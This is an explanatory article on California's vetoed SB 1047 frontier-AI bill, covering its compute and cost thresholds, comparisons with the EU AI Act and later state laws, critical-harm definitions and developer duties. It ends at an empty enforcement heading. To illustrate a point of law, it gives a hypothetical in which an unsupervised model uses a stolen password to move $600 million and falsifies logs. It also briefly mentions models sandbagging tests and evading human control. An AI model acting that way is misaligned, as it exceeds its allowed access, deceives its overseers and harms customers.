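# California's SB 1047, its veto, and the frontier AI laws that followed: what should trigger regulation of a powerful model?

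## What a regulatory trigger is, and why lawmakers chose training compute

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of very large artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required companies that build such models to test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents to the state. Over the next two years, three states approved lighter AI safety measures: SB 53 in California, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in New York, and SB 315 in Illinois. Much of the dispute over all four concerns which models and companies the law should cover.

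A condition that makes a legal duty apply is usually called a trigger. Lawmakers wrote these bills with rare and very severe harms in mind, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into the systems that run a power grid. Few models could plausibly do that, and nobody can tell which ones by inspection. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs fit the data. Reading the numbers reveals almost nothing about what the model can do. Developers find out by testing the finished model, and tests miss things. But some duties a legislature would want, such as guarding the weights against theft, do little good unless they start before training ends. So a law needs a trigger that someone can check early and that picks out roughly the right models.

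### Capability triggers and use triggers

Road law uses both capability triggers and use triggers. Many countries limit new motorcyclists to machines below a set engine power, wherever they ride. That limit is a capability trigger because it depends on what the machine can do. Taxi licensing is a use trigger because it depends on where and for what purpose someone uses the vehicle. An ordinary family car falls under the taxi rules once its driver starts carrying strangers for money.

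In 2026, California's legislature passed an AI bill with a clear use trigger. SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would forbid an employer to rely solely on an automated system when firing or disciplining a worker, and would require a human to corroborate the system's output if the employer relied primarily on it (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). These rules would apply regardless of the size of the model behind the software. In mid-September the bill was still waiting for Newsom's decision.

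SB 1047 and its successors rely on capability triggers. A motorcycle maker can state an engine's power on the day it leaves the factory, but nobody can do that for a model's abilities. A legislature must therefore either require someone to measure those abilities or choose another quantity that rises with them and is easier to measure. All four bills use the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy.

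The choice of trigger also determines who must comply. A developer trains a model, and a deployer uses it in work that affects other people, as an employer, hospital or bank might. Triggers based on use mostly apply to deployers, who choose the use, while triggers based on capability mostly apply to developers. One company can be both, and a developer can use a model internally for months before any customer sees it.

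In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute-based rules but accept that use triggers suit some harms better. They argue that discrimination in hiring, education or public services comes largely from how someone applies a model, so the rules should cover the application. The argument against relying on use triggers alone is that the worst harms come from uses nobody declares. A person planning an attack does not register a high-risk use, and a model can do damage during its developer's own tests, before it has a deployer. However, how dangerous an ability is depends partly on who can access the model and how well society can withstand an attack, and measurements at the training stage cannot capture either. Newsom drew on a version of that last point in his veto.

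### The parts of such a law

A law on dangerous models has four working parts, and lawmakers can get one right and another wrong.

The coverage rule decides which models or companies the law applies to, and the definition of harm sets out what those companies must try to prevent. American and European definitions of harm differ considerably. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the frameworks up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the current state bills all set the threshold at roughly 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The European Union's definition of a serious incident includes a single death, a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to the environment.

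The incident rule determines which events a company must report, and how soon. Coverage rules and incident rules are both triggers, but a law may cover a developer and still not require it to report a serious event.

The last part is the procedure for updating thresholds. CSIS gives reasons why a threshold might have to move in either direction. Lawmakers may want to raise it to exempt models just above it if those models run for a long time without serious trouble, or lower it if better methods give small models the abilities of large ones. In practice, it matters who may change the threshold and whether a legislature has to vote first.

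### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip makers quote a speed, in FLOP per second, and people confuse this speed with the total often enough that even CSIS describes FLOP as a rate.

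Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second at the relevant precision. Running at full speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The threshold in the American bills is 10^26 FLOP, equal to roughly 530,000 of those chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips running at full speed for a year. Chips do not reach full speed in real training runs, so reaching the threshold would take more chips or more time. The compute used in the largest runs had for some time been growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which it would grow tenfold in well under two years.

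Fine-tuning complicates the use of training compute as a trigger. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), defines it as adjusting a model's weights after the initial training by training it on new data. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the original compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. But fine-tuning and other improvements after the main run can raise a model's abilities as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would have. On those figures, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^26, while its official count would barely change.

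Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run. They argue that the scaling laws that justify the measure describe that run, and that recalculating the total every time a customer adjusts a model would be impractical. The EU's AI Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

### Why compute appealed

The strongest practical reason to use training compute was that it lets regulators impose duties before a model exists. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and many millions of dollars, so companies work out the total compute in advance. Tests of what the model can do and counts of its users come only after it exists.

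Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate and that outsiders can check. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm roughly how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is hard to manipulate because using less of it generally produces a worse model, whereas a developer might train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping its abilities otherwise intact.

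Training compute makes sense as a trigger only if it is related to danger. Researchers had found that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as its training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute correlates with fewer errors, fewer errors with greater general capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these correlations is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and critics disputed from the start that it was even that.

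Lawmakers also had a political reason to choose compute, because it costs money. In his announcement of the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Wiener put the cost of a 10^26 model at more than $100 million and promised that the duties would fall on a handful of very large developers and on no startups. Heim and Koessler estimated about $70 million, but they counted only the final training run and used a chip rental price they admit is optimistic. They also note that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so smaller firms can gradually afford to reach a fixed threshold.

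They recommend using compute as a first filter and little else. A crude measure should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and heavier duties should wait for a better measure, such as the results of those tests. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before it does a full risk assessment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly uses compute, capability and risk thresholds for different purposes. This principle is a useful standard for judging the state bills, since they differ much more in how heavy their duties are than in the number that triggers them.

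### Two precedents: 10^26 and 10^25

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined the models it covered by their abilities (Federal Register, 2023). A "dual-use foundation model" was a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. Companies building such models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of red-teaming, meaning organised attempts to find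 a system's flaws.

A company could not tell from that definition whether it had to report. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions and update them regularly. Until those were written, the threshold was more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model needs far less computation to become worrying. The 10^26 figure, which California later borrowed, was therefore a temporary substitute for a capability test, in an order that mainly required companies to provide information. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but according to CSIS, most state bills still use its compute threshold as their reference point.

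The EU's AI Act set a compute threshold ten times lower. In the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission's *General FAQ* explains as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

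A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

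The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The recital on designation, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, mentions the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. The number of users reflects how widely people have adopted the model, not what it can do. The power to designate lets the EU regulate a small but dangerous model without new legislation, but it also means a company below the threshold cannot be sure it will stay outside the rules. The Commission's AI Office has called training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as the legal news service Out-Law reported.

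### From February 2024 to December 2026

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047. The first version, which DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024) summarises, includes a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.
- 21 May 2024: the California Senate passes the bill.
- 15 August 2024: amendments drop the new office, narrow the attorney general's powers before any harm has occurred, and change the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", according to the bill tracker at Tech Policy Press.
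- 28 and 29 August 2024: the Assembly passes the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes it. That month he also asks three academics and policy experts to lead a report on governing the technology.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 17 June 2025: the resulting working group publishes its findings. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".
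- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- 9 July 2025: Wiener expands SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies, drawing on the working group's recommendations.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a year to the day after the veto.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act. Trump signs an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws.
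- By June 2026: Illinois approves SB 315.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, under which companies may volunteer to give the federal government access to models before release.
- July 2026: an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, puts the new state laws to a practical test.
- 2 August 2026: the European Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, with fines, takes effect.
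- About 1 December 2026: California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduce a bill to slow the development of AI. The headline in CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes its limits as "speed limits".

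## SB 1047: which models the bill covered

SB 1047's coverage rule changed repeatedly during 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, from the one Wiener introduced in February to the final (enrolled) text sent to the governor in September. That final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained from scratch on a very large scale or made by fine-tuning an existing covered model on a large scale.

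### The compute test and the dollar test

SB 1047 covered a model trained from scratch only if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that much computation would have cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

Wiener's reasons for choosing 10^26 operations appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis. Developers were thought to have used about 10^25 operations for the largest models of the time, and safety tests had found warning signs in those models but no hazardous abilities. He argued that nobody could rule out such abilities above 10^26 without testing. The threshold was therefore meant for models that did not exist yet. No model had reached $100 million in computing costs by July 2024 either, according to ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*.

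The dollar test valued a model's training computation at the market rental price, even if the developer had its own chips and cheap electricity, and it excluded wages and data. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million figure "largely meaningless" because AI startups routinely had training costs above it, and noted that several had raised well over $100 million from investors. But a startup could raise $300 million, spend it on staff, data and a dozen medium-sized models, and never train a covered one, so money raised is a poor guide to whether the bill applied.

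Both tests required a forecast, because the bill's first duties applied before training started. Companies plan large runs in advance, so this was usually manageable. But a developer might plan to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, like the results and continue past 10^26. It would then have a covered model without having met the bill's pre-training duties, and the bill had no rule for that situation.

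The definition did not take into account what a model was for, how many people used it or whether the developer released it, an omission that Newsom later objected to. A model did not have to be general-purpose, so a weather-forecasting model would have counted if it met both tests. A government agency that trained its own model would not have been a developer, because the bill defined "person" to include only private individuals and non-governmental organisations.

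The bill's geographical reach was less clear. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text did not require a developer to do business in the state. The final version did not add this requirement.

### Fine-tuned versions, copies and who answered for them

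A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million at market prices. Whoever did the fine-tuning then became its developer, with a developer's duties. Otherwise, the company that had trained the original remained the only developer.

The bill called the lesser variants "covered model derivatives". There were four kinds:

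- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had changed after training by means other than fine-tuning, for example by giving it access to tools
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy combined with other software

The original developer had to take reasonable care over derivatives as well as the model itself. Earlier drafts exempted derivatives from most requirements and defined them to include any copy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, that a developer could therefore train a model, copy it onto other hardware and claim the copy was exempt. The committee's amendments closed that loophole.

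The bill's safety duties fell on developers, and making a derivative of a covered model did not by itself make someone a developer. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations. Andreessen Horowitz misread the derivative clause as a threat to small companies. It argued that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, since the clause had no minimum cost or compute for most changes. Operators of very large computing clusters had separate duties to check on customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

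The firm was right on a narrower point. When it wrote on 2 August 2024, the fine-tuning rule set a compute threshold but no minimum cost, so Wiener's statement that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million was not quite accurate. The $10 million minimum came later that month. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists a new threshold for fine-tuned models among the August changes.

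That late addition seems to have introduced a drafting error. The drafters put the $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative as well as the definition of a covered model. Read literally, a fine-tuned copy then counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove a model's safeguards would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the original developer's duties over derivatives would not have applied to it. The sponsors clearly did not intend this, since their summary describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. A court might have agreed with them, because the bill called for liberal interpretation in line with its purposes, but the veto meant that no court had to decide.

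A deeper problem with using compute to measure fine-tuning was that fine-tuning takes only a small fraction of the compute used to train the original model. Heim and Koessler put that fraction at usually 1% and at most 14%. At 14%, a developer's fine-tuning would have reached the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations only if the base model had taken more than 2 × 10^26. At 1%, the base model would have needed 3 × 10^27. Almost nobody would have reached the threshold at first, so the original developer would have been responsible for nearly everything that others did to its model.

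The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could do this. Its analysis cites leaked and possibly unreliable figures that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was trained on 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). According to OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that training data. The committee concluded that regulators would need to learn how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe, so it wanted the threshold to be adjustable.

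Under an earlier draft, dated 5 June 2024, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, that threshold is 2.5 × 10^25, close to the fixed number in the final bill. For one trained with 10^27, it is 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the final number. The fixed number was easier to apply, because a company doing the fine-tuning did not need to know how much compute the original developer had used. Under the fixed number, responsibility would also pass to fine-tuners more readily as base models grew.

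### What $100 million buys

The compute test and the dollar test match only at a particular price of compute. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote in July of that year that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so the two thresholds were roughly the same.

Suppose that each chip carries out 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. This is roughly the speed of an NVIDIA H100, a leading chip in 2024, running at 40% of its peak. The chip time needed for 10^26 operations is then:

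10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost $139 million, so a model trained with slightly more passes both tests. The cost falls to $100 million at $1.44 per chip-hour. Below that price, a developer has to use more computation before the bill applies.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed to pass both tests | Deciding test |
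|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | Compute |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | Both |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | Dollar |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | Dollar |
| $0.25 | $17 million | 5.8 × 10^26 | Dollar |

The break-even price rises with the assumed speed, from $1.08 at 3 × 10^14 operations a second to $1.80 at 5 × 10^14. The bill required the developer's assessment to be reasonable but did not specify which chips to price or whether to use short-rental or long-contract rates, so a developer near the $100 million threshold would have had some room to choose. In 2024 the blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, cited rough calculations of $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips, and expected the next generation of chips to cut the cost further.

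On those numbers, the dollar test would likely have become the binding one almost immediately. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, as Heim and Koessler estimate, the effective threshold would have doubled at the same rate, reaching 4 × 10^26 operations four years after the break-even point. Inflation would have raised it slightly more, because the $100 million figure was to rise with California's consumer price index from January 2026. At 3% a year, it would have reached about $113 million after four increases.

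For fine-tuning, by contrast, the compute threshold would have continued to decide coverage for years. On the same assumptions, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the $10 million condition would have made no difference until the price fell below $0.48.

The rising threshold would have exempted cheaper models from companies some way behind the largest developers. The leaders would have stayed covered, because their training runs were growing much faster than computing prices were falling. This gave thezvi some comfort, since anyone training with only $100 million in 2026 would be following others who had already trained something bigger. But if a model trained for $150 million can help someone build a biological weapon, a model trained two years later for $75 million with the same amount of computation can presumably do so too, and SB 1047 would have covered only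 the earlier one. Better training methods would have widened the gap by letting developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations.

### The performance test that Wiener dropped

Earlier versions of the bill addressed this. The version Wiener introduced used 10^26 operations "in 2024" as its reference point, according to the law firm Benesch, and it also covered some models below that number with similar general capability. By March, the alternative test covered any model trained with enough computing power that its developer could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The comparison would use common benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models.

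The performance test fixed its comparison at 2024. As training methods improved, a developer would have needed fewer operations to match a 2024 model of that size, so the bill would have covered smaller and smaller training runs without being amended. The dollar test that replaced it had the opposite effect, raising the compute threshold over time.

Critics mostly objected that the performance test was unclear. Shortly after the bill appeared, *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, called the original wording "largely unintelligible" because it left the relevant benchmark and "similar general capability" undefined. The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was little certainty about what the March wording would mean in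 practice. They added that size was a bad measure of risk, since a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The committee also found the definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as common.

Another difficulty was that the comparison model did not exist. If the largest models in early 2024 had used about 10^25 operations, there were no benchmark scores for a 10^26 model. A developer would have had to estimate both how well such a model would have done and how well its own untrained model would do.

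ITIF's objection to making developers predict performance before training concerned a different part of the bill. Early versions exempted a developer from most of the duties if it certified, before training and under penalty of perjury, that its model would not be dangerous, for instance because it would perform worse than models that already counted as safe. ITIF replied that nobody could make such a prediction reliably, and cited academic work on frontier models that reached the same conclusion about new capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce called the certification rule a catch-22, since a developer could not know a model's abilities until it had trained the model. That overstated the problem, because a developer that could not certify could still train if it put safeguards in place first.

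ITIF's argument would apply to the performance test too, though less strongly. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that average performance rises predictably with compute, while performance on any individual task is harder to predict. The performance test relied on average performance, but self-certification required a developer to rule out specific dangerous abilities, which is much harder. A clearer version of the performance test, with named benchmarks and published reference scores, might have worked for a few years, until models got nearly everything on those benchmarks right.

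Wiener chose instead to remove the performance test, which was still in the bill when the Senate passed it in May. Soon after that vote, he announced at a town hall meeting that a model would also have to cost at least $100 million to be covered, as Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reports. The amendment of 5 June deleted the performance test and added the dollar test. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, gives two worries behind the change: many models might soon pass 10^26 operations, and the performance test might catch small developers whose models had merely caught up. A fixed dollar amount addressed both worries and gave Wiener a simple reply to the claim that the bill would burden startups.

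The option to self-certify was removed a few weeks later. The Assembly committee reasoned that the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain amount of compute were inherently risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them in advance. By July, a model's expected abilities no longer affected whether the bill covered it. Developers still had to assess what a model could do before using or releasing it, but only if the model was already covered under the compute and dollar thresholds.

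### What the state could change after 2026

The committee knew that the 10^26 threshold might prove too high or too low. In its analysis, it described one future in which a 10^25 model could cause mass casualties and another in which 10^26 models are harmless and testing them wastes time. To allow for both, it proposed letting a state body change the compute thresholds from January 2027. That body was at first the Frontier Model Division, but the August amendments abolished it and gave the power to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government.

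The final text required the agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating the compute thresholds for new models and for fine-tuning. If it missed the first deadline, the original thresholds stayed in force until it acted. The regulations had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted national and international standards, and had to target models posing a significant risk of critical harm. The agency also had to consider how much compute had been used to train covered models already identified as likely to cause such harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations.

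The June amendments had included several of these conditions, and the committee had described the agency's discretion as considerably constrained. Andreessen Horowitz still complained that the bill placed no "requirements or guardrails" on this power. The firm could more fairly have objected that words like "significant risk" leave a lot to judgement. The June wording had been tighter, allowing the agency to target only models that posed the greatest risk.

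The dollar figures limited the agency most, because only the legislature could change them, apart from the annual inflation adjustment. The committee presented this as a reassurance to small developers. It also acknowledged that lawmakers might have to step in if the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

The agency could have raised the compute threshold for new models freely, but in practice it could hardly have lowered it, because the bill would still have applied only when a developer spent more than $100 million on computation. Suppose the agency had decided in 2027 that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous, and had lowered the threshold to match the EU's. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, so the new threshold would have brought in only models above about 7 × 10^25 operations,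 where the cost reaches $100 million. At $1.44 per chip-hour or less, lowering the threshold from 10^26 would have had no effect. The agency would have had more room with fine-tuning, since the $10 million minimum buys about 7 × 10^24 operations at $2 per chip-hour, roughly a quarter of the original fine-tuning threshold.

The agency also could not add individual models below the thresholds, whereas the European Commission can designate such models under its own rules. If a model that was cheap to train had turned out to be capable of critical harm, California would have had to pass another law to bring it under SB 1047.

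## SB 1047: critical harm and the duties tied to it

Once a model passed the compute and dollar tests, its developer had to guard against what SB 1047 called "critical harm". The California Legislature's final text listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
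- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

A harm counted only if a covered model, or a derivative of one, had caused or "materially enabled" it. The bill did not say how many deaths or injuries made "mass casualties", so a court would have had to settle that. The weapons part of the definition required mass casualties and set no dollar threshold as an alternative. A radiological device that closed a port for a year without killing anyone could therefore have qualified only under the fourth part.

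The cyberattack part of the definition was narrower than it looks. "Critical infrastructure" meant systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in California, so an attack on a chain of clothes shops would probably not have counted, whatever it cost. The model also had to conduct the attack or supply precise instructions, a condition missing from the June draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed. If a model only wrote convincing emails that tricked a power company's staff into giving up their passwords, the case would have met the June wording but might not have met the final one.

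Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted the fourth category of critical harm removed and called it a vague catch-all in a letter of 23 July 2024 to the Assembly Appropriations Committee (Anthropic, 2024). The category stayed in the bill, but it covered only harms of "comparable severity", meaning about as bad as mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic also asked for an exclusion for American military and intelligence operations. Wiener said he was open to clarifying this, but the final definition had no such exclusion. A separate clause lifted the safety duties only where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

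### What did not count as critical harm

The first exclusion covered information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. An earlier draft excluded more, counting a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee pointed out that a robot's stabbing spree might then fall outside the bill, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors said they had only meant to exclude information that was easy to find elsewhere, so the committee narrowed the exclusion to information.

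The bill did not settle whether the exclusion applied when a model combined scattered facts from specialist journals into a workable plan for a weapon. Each fact would be public, but an ordinary person could not have assembled the plan. SB 53 later came closer to an answer by excluding only information that a public source offers in substantially the same form, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of that bill.

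thezvi, who supported SB 1047, read the final text more generously to developers. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* argues that a model "materially enables" a harm only if the person responsible could not have caused it by other means. The word "materially", which the drafters added in August, does suggest a substantial contribution. But the committee had deliberately removed a test much like the one thezvi describes, and a court might have hesitated to put it back.

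The second exclusion was for harms from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause harm. If a hacker used a covered model only to translate the menus of an existing attack tool, the tool's damage would not have counted as critical harm. The third excluded harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had not caused or materially enabled. This seems to have added little, because harm done by a model can usually be traced back to the model's creation.

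### Crimes without a criminal

Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind. Killing someone on purpose is murder, killing through gross negligence can be manslaughter, and a blameless accident is not a crime. Courts have no settled way to examine a model's state of mind, and the people who built and used it may have intended nothing wrong. The third limb avoided this problem by treating the model's conduct as if a human had done it.

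One category of critical harm in SB 1047 covered a model's own conduct and had four conditions. The model had to act with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision. Its conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. The same conduct by a human had to be a crime under California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or the solicitation or aiding of such a crime. The harm had to amount to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

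Suppose a payments company lets a covered model manage its cash overnight and tells it to meet a reserve target. One night the model finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to move $600 million from customers' accounts into the company's own. It then edits the transaction log so that the totals still match. Before anyone notices, the company pays the money to its lenders and collapses.

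Nobody was supervising, and customers lost their property. A human who did the same would have committed theft, which requires intent to take what belongs to someone else. Juries usually infer intent from conduct, and using a stolen password and falsifying the log would be strong evidence of it. The loss is also above $500 million, so this is a critical harm. Yet prosecutors might have no one to charge, because the employee gave a lawful instruction and nobody at the developer wanted the customers' money.

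The developer would not have been guilty of theft either. The definition only made this a loss that the developer had to take care to prevent, and the attorney general would still have had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's duties.

If the model misplaced a decimal point and sent the same $600 million to the wrong accounts, the third limb would probably not apply, because a clerk who made that mistake honestly would not be a thief. The customers would be just as badly off. The June draft was less clear. It covered conduct that would be a crime if undertaken by a human "with the requisite mental state", which a court could have read as an instruction to assume the intent. On that reading, many software errors would have looked like crimes. The final text dropped the phrase.

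The June draft was narrower in another way, because it covered only serious or violent felonies. California's legal lists of these felonies leave out most thefts that involve no weapon, threat or break-in, so the draft probably would not have covered the $600 million theft.

This limb also helps answer Andreessen Horowitz's objection that federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. Those laws punish people, so they do little when a model causes damage that no person intended. California's legislature took up a similar problem in civil law the following year, with a bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had caused the harm autonomously (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025).

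### From size to capability

The size tests determined only which developers had to check their models for danger. Before using or releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill prohibited use or release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would do so.

The two phrases set different tests. A model might be capable of helping to design a pathogen but pose little risk if its developer offered it only through a monitored service that blocked such requests. If the developer published the weights, anyone could remove those safeguards, and the risk might become unreasonable. SB 1047 covered models regardless of how they were released, but a developer could hardly judge whether a release was allowed without considering how the model would be released.

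Developers would have assessed their own models without needing a government agency's approval, as the sponsors' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* explains.

SB 1047 partly followed Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light duties to a crude measure like compute. Its strictest rule, the ban on release, depended on risk. But a developer that tested its model thoroughly and found it harmless would still have had to pay for a yearly audit and keep a published safety protocol up to date. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) noted that the audits would apply to all large-scale developers, whether or not their models could cause critical harm. Some duties were lighter for less dangerous models, since the bill asked for "appropriate" safeguards, and a harmless model might need hardly any.

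### The duties at each stage

Before training a covered model, the developer had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control
- write and follow a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and give the attorney general the full version on request
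- take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm

The protocol, the central part of the scheme, had to set out the developer's protections, testing procedure and conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. It also had to explain how the tests would account for changes people might make to the model after training. A developer could redact only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

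The shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. thezvi pointed out that this favoured developers who publish their weights, since they would not have to shut down the copies that are hardest to stop.

Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to:

- assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm
- record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them
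- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place
- take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to it

These duties would not have applied when a developer used a model solely for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Without this exception, a developer might have had to assess a model before it was allowed to run tests on it. The duties would have applied to other internal uses, so a company would have had to complete the assessment before using an unreleased model to write the company's own software.

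The exception also meant that a model could cause harm during its developer's tests before the assessment and safeguard duties applied. The pre-training duties, including the general duty to take reasonable care, would still have applied. A developer that gave a powerful model open internet access during a test might also have struggled to show that the evaluation was "reasonable", a word the bill did not define.

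Every year, the developer had to:

- review the protocol and re-evaluate its safeguards
- hire an independent auditor, from January 2026, and publish a redacted version of the report
- send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, for as long as the model remained in use

The first statement was due within 30 days of first use or release. It had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

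### Enforcement

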